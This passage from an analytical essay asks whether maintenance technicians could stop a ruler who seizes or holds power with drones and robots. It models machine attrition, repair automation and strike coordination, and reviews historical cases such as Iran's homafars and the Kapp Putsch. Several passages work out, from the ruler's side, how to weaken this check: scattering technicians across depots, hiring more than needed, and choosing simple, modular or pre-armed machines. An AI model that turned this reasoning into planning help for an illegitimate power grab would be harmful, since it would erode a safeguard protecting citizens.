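### Set against the length of a coup

A force that loses 15 percent of its machines a month would lose about 1 percent in 48 hours, the limit Sharp and Jenkins give for a successful coup. In the seven days that Powell and Thyne require, it would lose about 4 percent, or 15 percent even at the Black Hawk's rate. Breakdowns are therefore far too slow to stop a seizure of power. A walkout by support crews could affect those first days only by stopping daily tasks such as changing batteries, and only if the force used machines that had to fly or patrol repeatedly.

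A force has to last longer to hold power than to seize it. Damiba ruled Burkina Faso for about eight months before other officers overthrew him. In that time, a force of 100 machines with no repairs would shrink to 27. A ruler in his position would probably notice the losses in the second or third month, when he still had most of his machines and could look for new technicians.

The damage then depends on how long the ruler takes to find and train new technicians. If they are ready in two weeks, as Ukraine's spotters are, 92 of the 100 machines are still working when they start. If training takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time study, 57 are still working. If the machines are as hard to maintain as a Black Hawk, the force is gone long before the first class graduates. Simple machines fail more slowly and need less training to repair, so a ruler who planned for a strike by his crews would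 avoid the most sophisticated equipment.

However, if officers who are deciding whether to support the ruler learn that the technicians have walked out and that half the robots will be useless in four months, some may expect him to lose and, as Singh's theory predicts, turn against him while his force is still almost intact. They would do so only if they believed that he couldn't replace the technicians in time.

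## Whether machines can do the support work

If machines could charge, arm and repair other machines, a ruler whose technicians walked out would not need to train new ones. By late 2026 armed forces had automated much of the flying and some of the carrying, but people still fitted munitions and made repairs almost entirely by hand.

| Task | Automated in regular use | In trials or development | Still done by people |
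|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Routes for groups of bombers and cargo drones | One operator running several larger aircraft | Lining up a strike, the last minutes of a delivery |
| Carrying | Transport by robot, with short stretches driven alone | Longer drives without an operator | Steering, loading, freeing stuck robots |
| Charging and refuelling | Docks for small camera drones | Refuelling a ship with nobody aboard | Changing packs at launch sites |
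| Arming | Remote reloading on a few armed robots | Automated launch from ground robots | Fitting munitions |
| Fault-finding | Software that reports errors | A ship's power system that fixes some of its own faults | Opening the machine to find the cause |
| Repair | Almost nothing | Robots that build drones in a container | Nearly everything |

### Flying and carrying

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, uses route-planning software so that one pilot can handle up to five heavy bomber drones. Pilots spend most of a mission waiting, because the target may be 35 to 60 kilometres away and the flight takes over 25 minutes each way, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (2026). The pilot connects to each drone for a few minutes to line up its strike.

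If lining up takes five minutes and the round trip takes 50, each bomber needs its pilot for five minutes in every 55. In theory, one pilot could manage eleven. But two bombers may arrive at once, or wind and jamming may make one attack take longer, so a limit of five bombers per pilot seems sensible.

Having each pilot fly five bombers would reduce the unit's size only slightly, because pilots are a small part of it. Lasar's Group had 1,300 members in 2025, and 90 to 100 crews prepared drones each night, according to Censor.NET's *Lasar's Group*, which works out to 13 or 14 members per crew. If 100 crews had one pilot each and the software cut the number of pilots to 20, the group would need 80 fewer people, or 6 percent. If each crew also had a navigator and the same cut applied, the reduction would be 12 percent.

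Ukrainian units also control cargo drones in groups. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation, and the operator steers by hand only in the final minutes. One battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its deliveries within a month. Doubling deliveries also doubles the loads to pack and batteries to charge, so software that saves pilots time can add work for the support crew.

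Reconnaissance is easier to automate than bombing. With an add-on module from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, a small camera drone can fly itself to an observation point, stay for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the pilot only turns the camera. The company's head, Andrii Chulyk, estimates that reconnaissance makes up 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy, according to Euromaidan Press, though he has a commercial interest because his company sells the modules. A ruler who mainly wanted to watch a city would need this kind of autonomy.

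Ground robots now do much of the carrying that soldiers used to do on their backs, with more than 171,000 missions in the first ten months of 2026, but people still steer them. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives* describes a contest in December 2026 at which 20 military teams drove robots by remote control through mud, logs and tyres, and the judges scored the operators' skill as well as the machines. Robots made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid cross short stretches on their own when the radio link drops, and then the operator takes over again. The company's Oleh Fedoryshyn points out that Tesla needed ten years to get its autopilot working on marked highways, which are very different from cratered dirt roads.

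A capital city has marked roads, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but they still rely on human help. Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate in 2026 that remote staff in the Philippines help its cars in situations they can't resolve, according to Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory.

Somebody also has to load and prepare the robots. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes a mechanic with the call sign Chimera preparing attack robots in a workshop. His corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year, which would presumably give mechanics like him more work. The robots struggle with physical obstacles and can't clear a building as an infantry team can, so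 they won't be able to carry fresh batteries up to a rooftop launch site either.

### Charging and refuelling

A drone docking station is a weatherproof box with a landing pad. The drone lands by itself, the lid closes, and the station charges the battery or, in some models, swaps it for a full one. Several companies sell these stations, and some American police departments use them to send camera drones to emergency calls.

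Docks could remove most of the labour of charging drones. Suppose a ruler wants 100 camera drones in the air around the clock, each flying for 30 minutes at a time. If people change the batteries, they must make 4,800 changes a day. At five minutes each, this takes 400 hours a day, or 70 people working 40-hour weeks. With docks that recharge a drone in 45 minutes, the ruler needs 250 drones and 250 docks, because each drone flies for 30 minutes out of every 75.

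Each of those drones would need about 19 charges a day. A battery pack that lasts 400 to 500 charges would wear out in three or four weeks, so a technician would have to replace the pack at every dock about every three weeks. If each visit takes two hours, including cleaning and checking the propellers, the visits add up to 167 hours a week, or about four people's work. The flight times and visit lengths are invented, but they could be off by a lot and the work would still take far fewer than 70 people.

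This is good evidence that support crews won't stop a coup, at least where the machines are used only for surveillance. The docks on sale charge camera drones but don't attach bombs or check their fuses, so a ruler who also wanted to strike people with drones would still need munitions specialists.

Refuelling large machines has proved harder. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a 180-foot ship called *Defiant*, which has no cabins or passageways and is supposed to operate for up to a year with nobody aboard. In September 2025 it received water through a fuelling probe with nobody aboard, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. The method still needs people on the ship that supplies the fuel. In 2026 the destroyer USS *Chafee* refuelled another uncrewed vessel, *Seahawk* (Barrett 2026, *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling*). An uncrewed vessel refuelled this way depends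 on a warship's crew, who could refuse to refuel it.

### Arming, finding faults and repairing

Automation has made the least progress in tasks that involve handling small parts or explosives. The investment firm a16z lists machinery for launching, recovering and reloading drones among the things the United States still has to build. The firm invests in defence technology, so it has a reason to advertise this gap, but Ukrainian soldiers describe similar trouble. According to Euromaidan Press, Yevhen Lesin of the Nemesis drone brigade has warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and takes more people, not fewer.

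A ruler could reduce the work of arming drones by buying them with the warhead already inside, as armies buy missiles. That would move the dangerous work to a factory, and the launch crew would do little more than follow a checklist. This suits one-way drones, but a bomber that returns for another load still needs a person or a machine to attach it.

Software can detect only some faults. AI can analyze flight records and write a software fix, and some machines can now diagnose faults in some of their own parts. Arc is building a power system for *Defiant* that monitors itself and can handle some faults without help, according to MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026). It also allows the high-voltage equipment to be started remotely, which used to require a technician. These are a supplier's promises about a system it has not yet installed,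 but good design can remove the need for people to do jobs such as switching on and resetting equipment.

A cracked solder joint or a half-loose plug is harder to diagnose, because the sensors may show only that something has stopped. Just Tech describes a laboratory where two engineers said "There are thirty possibilities" when a four-legged robot lost contact with its control system.

The same laboratory had a humanoid robot that broke down often enough for a senior roboticist to predict the repair time, which he put at ten hours of continuous work. Repairs often took from several days to two weeks and needed several people. Even experienced people made mistakes halfway through and had to take everything apart again. The humanoid was poorly suited to doing these repairs itself. Its demonstration video included one second of it taking the cap off a bottle, which it had managed, jerkily,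 only after months of failed attempts.

Other demonstrations hid people more directly. At one conference, a humanoid hugged a speaker on request while an operator wearing a headset controlled it out of the audience's sight. At a race, four engineers accompanied another humanoid round the course, two steering it and two holding a frame in case it fell. Anyone who uses such videos to estimate how many people a robot force needs will guess too low.

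This fieldwork has limits as evidence. Research robots break more often than finished products because researchers keep giving them new tasks. A paper from the same project came out in 2024, and robots' hands and software have improved since. But a bottle cap is much easier to handle than a drone motor with four screws and three wires.

Repair is also hard because it takes many steps, and each one can fail. If a robot succeeds at 95 percent of steps and a repair has 20 of them, it completes only 36 percent of repairs without a mistake. At 99 percent per step, it completes 82 percent. But a robot that succeeds at 95 percent of steps can complete 95 percent of repairs if it always recognises a failed step and gets one more try. The second try is only possible if the first did no damage, so it can often recover from dropping a screw but seldom from tearing a cable.

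Robots assemble things reliably in factories, where each part arrives in the same position every time. Crashed drones are each damaged differently and may be wet or full of mud. I expect robots to take over sorting and stripping wrecks, where mistakes do little harm, some time before they take over repairs.

### The US Navy's smaller crews

In 2001 the US Navy started an initiative called optimal manning to run ships with fewer people and more automation. By 2009 the crews of its cruisers and destroyers were about 16 percent smaller, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 2010 the Navy concluded that the cuts had harmed readiness and began adding sailors back.

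GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that rising maintenance costs had offset the savings in pay and that the backlog of repairs had grown. GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) reports that the automated systems did not work as intended, which led to large increases in maintenance costs and then to bigger crews.

In the 2017 study, Navy officials blamed longer deployments and other factors as well as smaller crews, and GAO did not work out how much each contributed. Some of the crew cuts also came from changes to the standards the Navy used to turn an estimated workload into a number of posts, rather than from automation. The evidence against automation is therefore weaker than the 2022 summary suggests.

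The US Navy's crew estimates are evidence that planners undercount maintenance. GAO found that the Navy's standard working week probably overstated the time sailors had for productive work, and that the Navy did not measure the work they did in port. After the Navy revised its methods, the required crew of its main class of destroyer rose by 32 people, about 10 percent. A ruler's staff could easily make the same mistake if they based the number of technicians they keep on the hours that robots spend on patrol.

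The Navy took nine years to decide that it had cut too far, though. Ships with too few maintainers kept sailing while the maintenance backlog grew. A ruler who needs his machines for only three months could let a similar backlog grow and never have to clear it.

Ships with no crew are a harder test, because nobody aboard can make repairs. DARPA calls reliability "the new hardest problem" for such ships. The uncrewed ship *Defiant* covered about 2,100 nautical miles in September 2025, then spent the winter in California while engineers made changes to improve its reliability, and returned to the water in February 2026. MarineLink now reports that it can operate for up to 90 days without people aboard. An older uncrewed vessel, *Sea Hunter*, sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew, but people from an escort ship briefly boarded it to check the propulsion, a16z reports.

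Seven companies have been testing uncrewed vessels for the Navy since summer 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare*. The Navy asked for a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, a trip of 100 hours, so a vessel could meet the requirement and still need a mechanic every week.

The Navy also does not know how many fewer people it will need if it uses uncrewed vessels. In 2022 it planned to spend $4.3 billion on 21 of them, and GAO found that the estimate left out the cost of operating and maintaining them. The vessels would still need some crew ashore or on other ships, but the Navy had not yet determined how many. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that the Navy has researched such systems for decades, with limited success in turning the research into programmes to buy them. It attributes much of this to changes of leadership and to offices competing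 for money, problems that a dictator might not have.

### Throwing machines away

A ruler can avoid repairs by discarding whatever breaks. This uses more labour in total but moves it to the factory. If 15 robots in a force of 100 ground robots break down each month and each repair takes five hours, the repairs take 75 hours a month, about half of one technician's time. If the ruler replaces the robots instead and each takes 200 hours to build, the factory needs 3,000 hours of labour a month, or 19 workers.

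A ruler might gladly depend on 19 more factory workers if it meant needing half a technician less. The technician works beside the machines in the capital and can see what they do. The factory workers may live in another country, and they may have finished the job before the coup, believing they were filling an ordinary army order. If they stop work, the ruler can keep drawing on his stockpile. The trade helps him less if the country's own workers build the robots and the fighting lasts long enough to exhaust the stockpile.

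Better drones can reduce the labour on both sides. Sine Engineering argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. Chulyk says a drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm costs $2,000 to $3,000, while ten simple drones at $400 to $500 each cost $4,000 to $5,000. Preparing one drone instead of ten also saves hours of bench work. The estimate of ten is at the optimistic end. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a cheaper targeting add-on, says the add-on makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times as effective.

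Factories may also need fewer workers. The American company Machina has a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build LUCAS attack drones at remote sites, but it has not yet done so (Altman 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). Even a successful container factory would need deliveries of engines and electronics, and someone to look after its robots.

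### Swapping modules

The other way to avoid repair is to build a machine from a few units that are easy to remove. A soldier can then replace a whole circuit board instead of finding the burnt component on it. If a robot's fault has thirty possible causes, all within six such modules, he can swap the modules one at a time until the robot works. At ten minutes a swap, this takes an hour at worst and 35 minutes on average.

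This works only when the fault is inside a module. If the fault is in the wiring between two modules, he can replace all six and the robot still won't work. He also needs a spare of each kind at every depot, and broken modules pile up until someone repairs them elsewhere or the ruler buys more. Forty depots with two spares of each of the six modules need an initial stock of 480 modules.

Modular design fairly clearly changes the politics of support work by splitting one skilled job into a simple one near the machine and a skilled one that can be done later. A ruler can give the simple job to any soldier he trusts, so replacing a striking crew takes perhaps a day of training instead of months. *Defiant* is a similar case on a larger scale. DARPA says that its simplified hull lets shipyards that normally serve yachts, tugs and workboats build and maintain it, which gives an owner far more yards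 to choose from if one refuses.

Modules also make repair easier for robots. A robot arm that can't trace a fault may well be able to swap a cartridge, since the designer can put the cartridge's handle where the arm will reach. The first useful repair robots will probably work on machines designed for robots to repair. Such robots would be little help with today's drones in Ukraine, which come in hundreds of models.

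### Robots that maintain robots

Repair robots also break down, so they need other robots to repair them, and those break down too. Whether this regress ever ends depends on how much upkeep each robot needs.

Let *r* be the amount of repair work that one repair robot needs, divided by the amount it can do. If the ruler's patrol machines need 50 repair robots, those 50 need another 50*r* to maintain them, which need another 50*r*², and so on. When *r* is less than one, each added group is smaller than the one before, and the total is 50/(1 − *r*) repair robots. When *r* is one or more, the groups never shrink, and no number of robots is enough.

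| Upkeep each repair robot needs (*r*) | Repair robots needed to do the work of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 500 |
| 1 or more | No number is enough |

The humanoid in Just Tech's laboratory gives a rough idea of what *r* might be at first. Its repair takes ten hours. If three people work on the repair and the robot then runs for 40 hours before the next one (the three and the 40 are guesses), it needs 30 hours of repair labor for every 40 hours it works. If robots repaired as fast as people, *r* would be 0.75, and the ruler would need 200 robots. If they worked at half that speed, *r* would be 1.5.

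In that case the robots would increase the number of people needed. Fifty people could maintain the patrol machines themselves. If 50 robots did the work instead, at the speed of people, and each hour they worked required 1.5 hours of repair by people, the ruler would need 75 people. Repair robots therefore begin to save labour at the same point where the regress converges. Below that point, replacing each person takes 1/(1 − *r*) robots, which is about one at the top of the table and ten near the bottom.

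Industrial machines often run for weeks on a few hours of maintenance, so a low *r* is possible. Robots with hands have many more small parts to wear out, but they also get better and cheaper each year. This is why Cotra can estimate that self-sufficient AI is ten years away and Lee that it is fifty, even though they are looking at much the same machines.

The calculation is based on hours of work, not the kind of work. If repair robots can do 95 percent of the maintenance and *r* is 0.5, the ruler needs about 90 robots and the equivalent of five people for the rest. In one city, those five could drive from depot to depot. With 40 depots across a country, he would face the problem of Lee's last one percent and need someone near each depot.

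Faults that hit every robot at once are the worst case for such a force. If a bad software update stops all 90 repair robots, they can't restart one another, and five people have to restart them by hand while the patrol machines wear out. The ruler could install each update on half of the robots first and wait a week before updating the rest, but he would still have reason to stay on good terms with those five people.

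## Whether technicians have stopped rulers before

As long as machines need people to maintain them, a ruler has to worry that those people will stop working. There are few past cases of technicians resisting a ruler, and nearly all involve piloted aircraft, railways or power stations. The best known is from Iran, where air force technicians turned against the monarchy in February 1979 and fought its elite troops less than two days before the monarchy fell.

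### Iran's homafars

The Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, spent heavily on his air force. It grew from 22,000 people in 1971 to 100,000 in 1978, with 459 combat aircraft, according to Roberts (1996), *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military*. But skilled maintenance workers were scarce. In 1977, half of all Iranian military personnel couldn't read or write, and 2,728 American civilian technicians were helping to modernise the armed forces, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ARMY vi. Pahlavi Period*.

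The air force's own technicians were called homafars. Roberts describes them as contract workers, technically civilians, who wore uniforms and ranked between officers and non-commissioned officers. They were well paid but could have earned much more in private companies. The air force made them stay after their contracts ran out. Both officers and enlisted men treated them as outsiders.

Most of these were job complaints that a better employer could have resolved. The Shah's government did buy off other workers in autumn 1978, granting pay rises after a million civil servants and government workers went on strike, according to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*.

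By January 1979 mass protests and strikes had paralysed the country, and homafars at several air bases had joined the strikes. The Shah left on 16 January, leaving behind a prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar, whom few people obeyed. The revolution's leader, the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini, returned from exile on 1 February. A week later a large group of air force men went to the school in Tehran where he was staying and saluted him as their commander-in-chief. A newspaper printed a photograph of the salute, and the high command called it an obvious fake, according to Sahimi's *The Ten Days That Changed Iran* (2010). Sahimi calls the men junior officers, but other accounts identify them as homafars.

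The fighting began the next evening at Farahabad, an air base in east Tehran. In Sahimi's account, state television showed film of Khomeini's return, air force cadets at the base began a religious chant, officers loyal to the Shah insulted them, and the two sides started shooting. Roberts writes that soldiers fired on homafars who were demonstrating for Khomeini, dates the shooting to 10 February and puts the dead at 20 to 70. In both accounts, the Imperial Guard, the Shah's elite unit, then attacked the rebels and failed to defeat them. Civilians broke the curfew to help, the rebels' side raided the armoury, and guns spread through the city. Defenders of the air force academy disabled five tanks and captured three. At 2 pm on 11 February, the radio broadcast a statement in which the senior commanders declared the armed forces neutral. By Sahimi's account, this was about forty hours after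 the first shots.

The homafars' rifles mattered far more in those forty hours than their refusal to repair anything. Nobody was using fighter jets against the crowds in Tehran, so grounding them all would have done little to weaken the generals. The tanks that attacked the base belonged to the army, not the air force. The most famous revolt by technicians is therefore weak evidence that withholding maintenance can bring down a ruler, and much better evidence that people with ready access to weapons can.

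### An army that was already breaking up

Roberts quotes a judgement that the homafars were "decisive in precipitating the final split in the army". Martins (2023), in *Learning From Khomeini*, argues that the army's decisive collapse came before the fighting. By then, Imperial Guardsmen had murdered some of their own officers, the army had replaced a division commander because of dissent throughout his unit, and senior generals were already talking to the revolutionaries.

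An estimated 60 percent of military personnel also deserted during the uprising of late 1978 and early 1979, according to *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics* (Gasiorowski 2002). That would be almost 250,000 of the 413,000 people in the armed forces, though some may have gone home only after the monarchy fell.

The Shah had also weakened his generals. Fearing a coup, he made the heads of the army, navy and air force report to him separately and stopped them from planning together. Encyclopaedia Iranica calls the military "structurally immobilized" without him. *How the Shah's Imperial Army Failed to Protect the Pahlavi Dynasty*, which draws on over 100 hours of recorded interviews with his former commanders and officials, also attributes the military's failure to his personal control, and adds that the military refused to follow Bakhtiar. On 10 February, while his men were fighting the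 rebels, the commander of the Imperial Guard sent Khomeini's side a message that the Guard would not join any action against the people.

General Abdolali Badrei, who commanded the ground forces, still wanted to fight and spent 10 February planning a military takeover of Tehran. A major who worked in his office copied the plans and maps, left the building and called a newspaper from a public telephone. The revolutionaries already knew much of the plan, but Sahimi thinks its publication ended it. Support staff can hinder a coup this way without a strike or followers. A drone technician who noticed something odd in the orders a week before a coup could do the same.

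The monarchy would almost certainly have fallen even without the homafars. They probably hastened its end and made a last coup attempt much harder by drawing the Guard into a battle that it lost in front of the whole city. Badrei told the other commanders on 11 February that his forces had been incapable of any action "as of last night". Roberts similarly calls the fight at Farahabad a catalyst, and attributes the army's defeat mainly to soldiers who didn't want to shoot their countrymen and generals who couldn't act without the Shah.

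Civilian workers did damage more slowly. By November 1978, striking oil workers had cut exports to less than a fifth of normal. Electricity workers blacked out Tehran at nine every evening, according to an American Marine's memoir published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The Marine's hotel stayed lit because it had a generator.

### Technicians on the other side

Seventeen months later, technicians from the same air force took part in an attempt to overthrow Khomeini. The plotters meant to seize the Nuzhih air base in July 1980, take its fighter-bombers and use three of them to bomb Khomeini's house. Two technicians from the base were to meet the pilots at a teahouse and guide them in. They never came, probably because Revolutionary Guards had already blocked the road. According to Gasiorowski, the government arrested 284 participants, including about thirty pilots and an unstated number of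 air force support staff, and executed 144.

The technicians in the plot may have disliked the revolution all along, so their involvement does not show that technicians as a group had changed their minds. The plot is still relevant because a coup needs only some technicians to help, and a workforce of thousands will usually include some who want to.

The homafars also kept striking. A former Iranian pilot recalls that they were "often on strike" in 1980, and that he was returning from a meeting with some of the protesters on the day Iraq invaded (Dadpay and Azodi, 2020, *How the Iranian air force turned the tide of the Iran-Iraq war*). On the second day of the war, the air force sent 140 fighter-bombers against Iraq, so enough technicians must have been working. They would strike over a grievance but return to work to defend the country. A ruler could therefore try to get a reluctant crew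 back to work by announcing that a foreign enemy is behind his opponents.

### Strikers, transport crews and an engine factory

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, head of the German government. The elected ministers escaped, and a call for a general strike went out in the name of the Social Democrats among them. Up to 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost its trams, its trains and most of its gas and electricity. Many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Germany had set up a volunteer corps the previous September to run essential services during strikes, but it was far too small to replace millions of strikers. Kapp gave up after four days.

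His soldiers could still shoot, and as they marched out of Berlin they fired into a jeering crowd and killed about a dozen people. The strikers had made Germany ungovernable without disabling the soldiers' weapons. Similarly, an electricity strike can black out a city and still leave the drones charged. The Kapp Putsch is therefore an example of a whole society refusing to cooperate, including its technicians.

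When French generals revolted in Algiers in 1961, air crews flew transport planes away or invented faults, which is closer to what a drone crew might do. The generals held Algiers with paratroopers, but to threaten Paris they had to cross the Mediterranean. They needed transport planes within a few days and couldn't get replacements. These were the best possible conditions for a support crew, but pilots did most of the obstruction. An autonomous drone has nobody aboard to fly it to the other side, so a drone crew could only copy the invented faults.

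In the clearest case of withheld maintenance, workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused in March 1974 to overhaul jet engines from Chile's air force. The engines came from Hawker Hunters, the type of aircraft that had bombed the presidential palace during General Pinochet's coup six months earlier. An inspector recognised the engines, and the union backed him. They rusted outside in crates until lorries took them away one night in 1978.

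Those workers had a union, a legal system and safety from Pinochet's police, most of which a technician inside a dictatorship lacks. They kept the boycott going for four years. Yet Pinochet stayed in power until 1990, because he controlled Chile with soldiers and secret police and could do without a few jet engines. A similar boycott would do more harm to a ruler who used the machines being repaired to control the population.

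### When the work went on

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. Doctors, teachers, bank staff and railway workers walked out in huge numbers, and thousands of soldiers and police deserted over the next two years, including some from the air force. But the air force kept flying, and it bombed more heavily as the civil war spread. Russia supplied aircraft, parts and training. Many military families also live in closed compounds, so a mechanic who deserts often leaves his wife and children under the army's control.

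In Syria, tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after the 2011 uprising, and in June 2012 a pilot flew his fighter to Jordan and asked for asylum. But the air force began regularly bombing rebel-held towns that summer and continued for years with Russian and Iranian help. Some of its ground crews must have known the purpose of their work. Some loaded helicopters with barrel bombs, drums packed with explosives and scrap metal, for use on city districts.

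In Syria, enough mechanics kept working through thirteen years of war that President Assad's aircraft were still bombing when his government collapsed in December 2024. Infantrymen, rather than mechanics, helped bring down the government by refusing to keep fighting.

Cases like these, in which technicians kept working, are harder to find than refusals, so the record makes refusal look more common than it was. A strike makes news, and a director made a documentary about the East Kilbride boycott forty years later, but routine maintenance during a coup gets little attention. Suppose that technicians had a chance to refuse in 100 coups and crackdowns and did so in 10. If historians describe nine of those 10 cases and nine of the other 90, a reader who finds all 18 would conclude that technicians refuse half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

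Some refusals also go unrecorded, which creates a smaller bias the other way. A technician who reports a working engine as broken has good reason to keep it secret, at least until the ruler has gone. Such refusals are probably far fewer than the ordinary days of work that nobody wrote down.

### Technicians compared with soldiers

The homafars differed from today's drone technicians in ways that made their revolt easier. The table's figures for soldiers and drone technicians are for a small coup force of the kind estimated earlier.

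| | Soldiers | Homafars in 1979 | Drone technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | One or two thousand | Part of an air force of 100,000 | Dozens to hundreds |
| Arms | Their own rifles | An armoury on the base | Few rifles, though some handle munitions |
| Distance from the victims | Often a few metres | The same city | Often out of sight |
| Knowledge of the purpose | Plain once they face a crowd | Plain, after a year of protests | May be unclear until a new government announces itself |
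| Replacement | Another unit, within hours | Slow, since few recruits could learn the work | A day to many months, depending on the job |
| Acting together | Live and train as a unit | Lived on large bases | Small groups, often at separate depots |

Distance from the protesters may be the most important factor after numbers. Demonstrators in Iran put flowers in the barrels of soldiers' guns, and conscripts faced relatives and friends. Roberts reports that the government sometimes kept soldiers in their barracks so they wouldn't hear the crowd's appeals. According to Martins, the American ambassador noticed that the troops guarding him avoided the protesters for the same reason. A ruler with 200 technicians in a few locked depots could isolate them much more thoroughly and still have his machines on the streets.

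Distance from the crowd also has an advantage. A soldier facing a crowd may shoot because he is frightened or because the man beside him has just fired. A technician has hours of quiet work to think about what he is doing, and he may be able to see the results of yesterday's work on his phone.

Soldiers and technicians can both refuse without admitting it. A soldier can aim high, and a technician can leave a connector loose. But a loose connector disables one drone, while a soldier who brings his whole company over to the opposition gives it a hundred armed people.

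Replacement is the only row in the table that may favor technicians over soldiers. A ruler who loses a company of infantry can send another if he has one he trusts, but loyal infantry can't replace the only people who can trace a fault in a ground robot's control system.

Technicians generally look like a weaker check on rulers than soldiers. The homafars were an unusually strong group of technicians because they were numerous, trained, housed together and close to weapons, and they rebelled when most of the army was already wavering. Few drone workshops would have more than one or two of these advantages.

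### One by one or all together

Whether refusals stop a force depends on whether technicians decide independently or influence each other. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 technicians and needs 600 of them to keep his machines running. Each has a 0.3 probability of refusing, regardless of what the others do. On average 700 stay, which is enough to keep the force running. The standard deviation is about 14.5 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), so 600 is almost seven standard deviations below the average, and the chance that fewer than 600 stay is less than one in a billion.

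Now suppose they all decide together, with a 0.3 chance of a complete walkout. Each technician is as likely to refuse as before, and the average number of refusals is still 300, but the force stops three times in ten because the refusals are coordinated.

Real workforces fall between the two, because people who share a workshop tend to stay or leave together. In the table, the probability stays at 0.3 and only the size of the groups that decide together changes.

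| How the technicians decide | Average number refusing | Chance that the force stops |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 300 | Less than one in a billion |
| 40 depots of 25 people | 300 | 6% |
| Four workshops of 250 people | 300 | 35% |
| All 1,000 together | 300 | 30% |

Technicians split among four large workshops stop the force slightly more often than one united workforce does. The ruler needs three of the four workshops, so a strike in any two is enough. A ruler who understood this would scatter his technicians over many small depots, which cuts the risk of a stoppage from 35 to 6 percent but requires more guards.

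The outcome also depends on how many technicians the ruler needs. If he needed 750 of his 1,000, scattered individual refusals would stop him almost every time, because only about 700 would stay. He can solve this by hiring more technicians than he needs. If he needs 600 and 30 percent refuse, employing about 900 is nearly always enough. Hiring more doesn't help if everyone walks out.

A small group of specialists may be able to stop the force without organising. If only 12 people can trace difficult faults and the force needs eight of them, five refusals are enough to stop it. If each refuses independently with the same probability of 0.3, there is a 28 percent chance that at least five will refuse. These 12 might matter more than the other 988, at least until the ruler notices and bribes them.

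The weakest part of this argument is the figure of 0.3, which is invented. Technicians also watch one another, so the real probability would change during the crisis. If Singh's reasoning about officers applies to technicians, the probability might stay close to zero for days, then jump once a few workshops had walked out and nothing had happened to them.

### Protecting people who refuse

Some countries' laws protect soldiers who refuse certain orders. A German soldier commits no offence by ignoring an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and he must not obey an order that would make him commit a crime. Germany's constitution also gives citizens a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if nothing else can stop him. In the United States, members of the armed forces must obey lawful orders, and military courts presume that an order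 is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks being wrong. American civil servants have some protection against punishment for refusing an order that would require them to break the law, but they aren't allowed to strike.

These rules are much easier to apply to someone ordered to fire than to a technician ordered to charge batteries. An order to shoot at a peaceful crowd is plainly illegal, but an order to charge batteries is almost always legal. A technician who refuses it has to prove what someone else was going to do with the batteries.

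A law could deal with this by specifying a triggering event instead of which orders to refuse. For example, once the supreme court or the speaker of parliament declares that someone is trying to seize power illegally, everyone who services armed machines could be required to stop preparing them for use inside the country. A technician would no longer have to judge the matter alone, and he would know that every other technician had heard the same instruction at the same moment. That would move the workforce from the first row of the table towards the last. De Gaulle did something similar in France in 1961 when he went on the radio and forbade soldiers to obey the rebels, which let the crews who invented engine trouble tell themselves that they were following orders.

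Under such a law, a foreign enemy could fake the declaration during a war, or a speaker who hated the president might make it over an ordinary quarrel. Requiring two institutions to agree would reduce both risks, although plotters might then block the declaration by arresting one of the two people needed to make it. Air defences would need an exemption. Depots would also need more than one channel for receiving the declaration, because plotters who controlled the only one could keep technicians from hearing it.

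Technicians who work for companies need a different arrangement, because their employer can usually dismiss them for refusing work, and the company may owe damages if it stops servicing the machines. A government's maintenance contracts could end the duty to provide service when such a declaration is made, require the company to withdraw its staff, and guarantee that they keep their pay and jobs. The company would then make the decision for everyone at once. The American contractors in Afghanistan left this way, on instructions from above, so no one had to be the first to stop work.

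Plotters who won would repeal the law, and a technician who had relied on it might go to prison anyway. The law has force because the plotters might lose, and a technician who kept working after a lawful declaration could then be put on trial. Crews would also have to know about the law beforehand. Armies teach soldiers the laws of war in basic training, and courses for drone mechanics could include an hour on this duty.

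## Whether compliant support workers can be found

A law that protects technicians who refuse to work does little good if the ruler can hire people who won't refuse. Rulers have long worried that soldiers would refuse orders, and many have responded by recruiting relatives, members of their own sect or foreigners.

### Relatives and foreigners

Coup-proofing means arranging the armed forces so that no group inside them can overthrow the ruler. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) studies how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. They gave the most sensitive posts to people tied to them by family, tribe or sect. They also built a second army to balance the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another.

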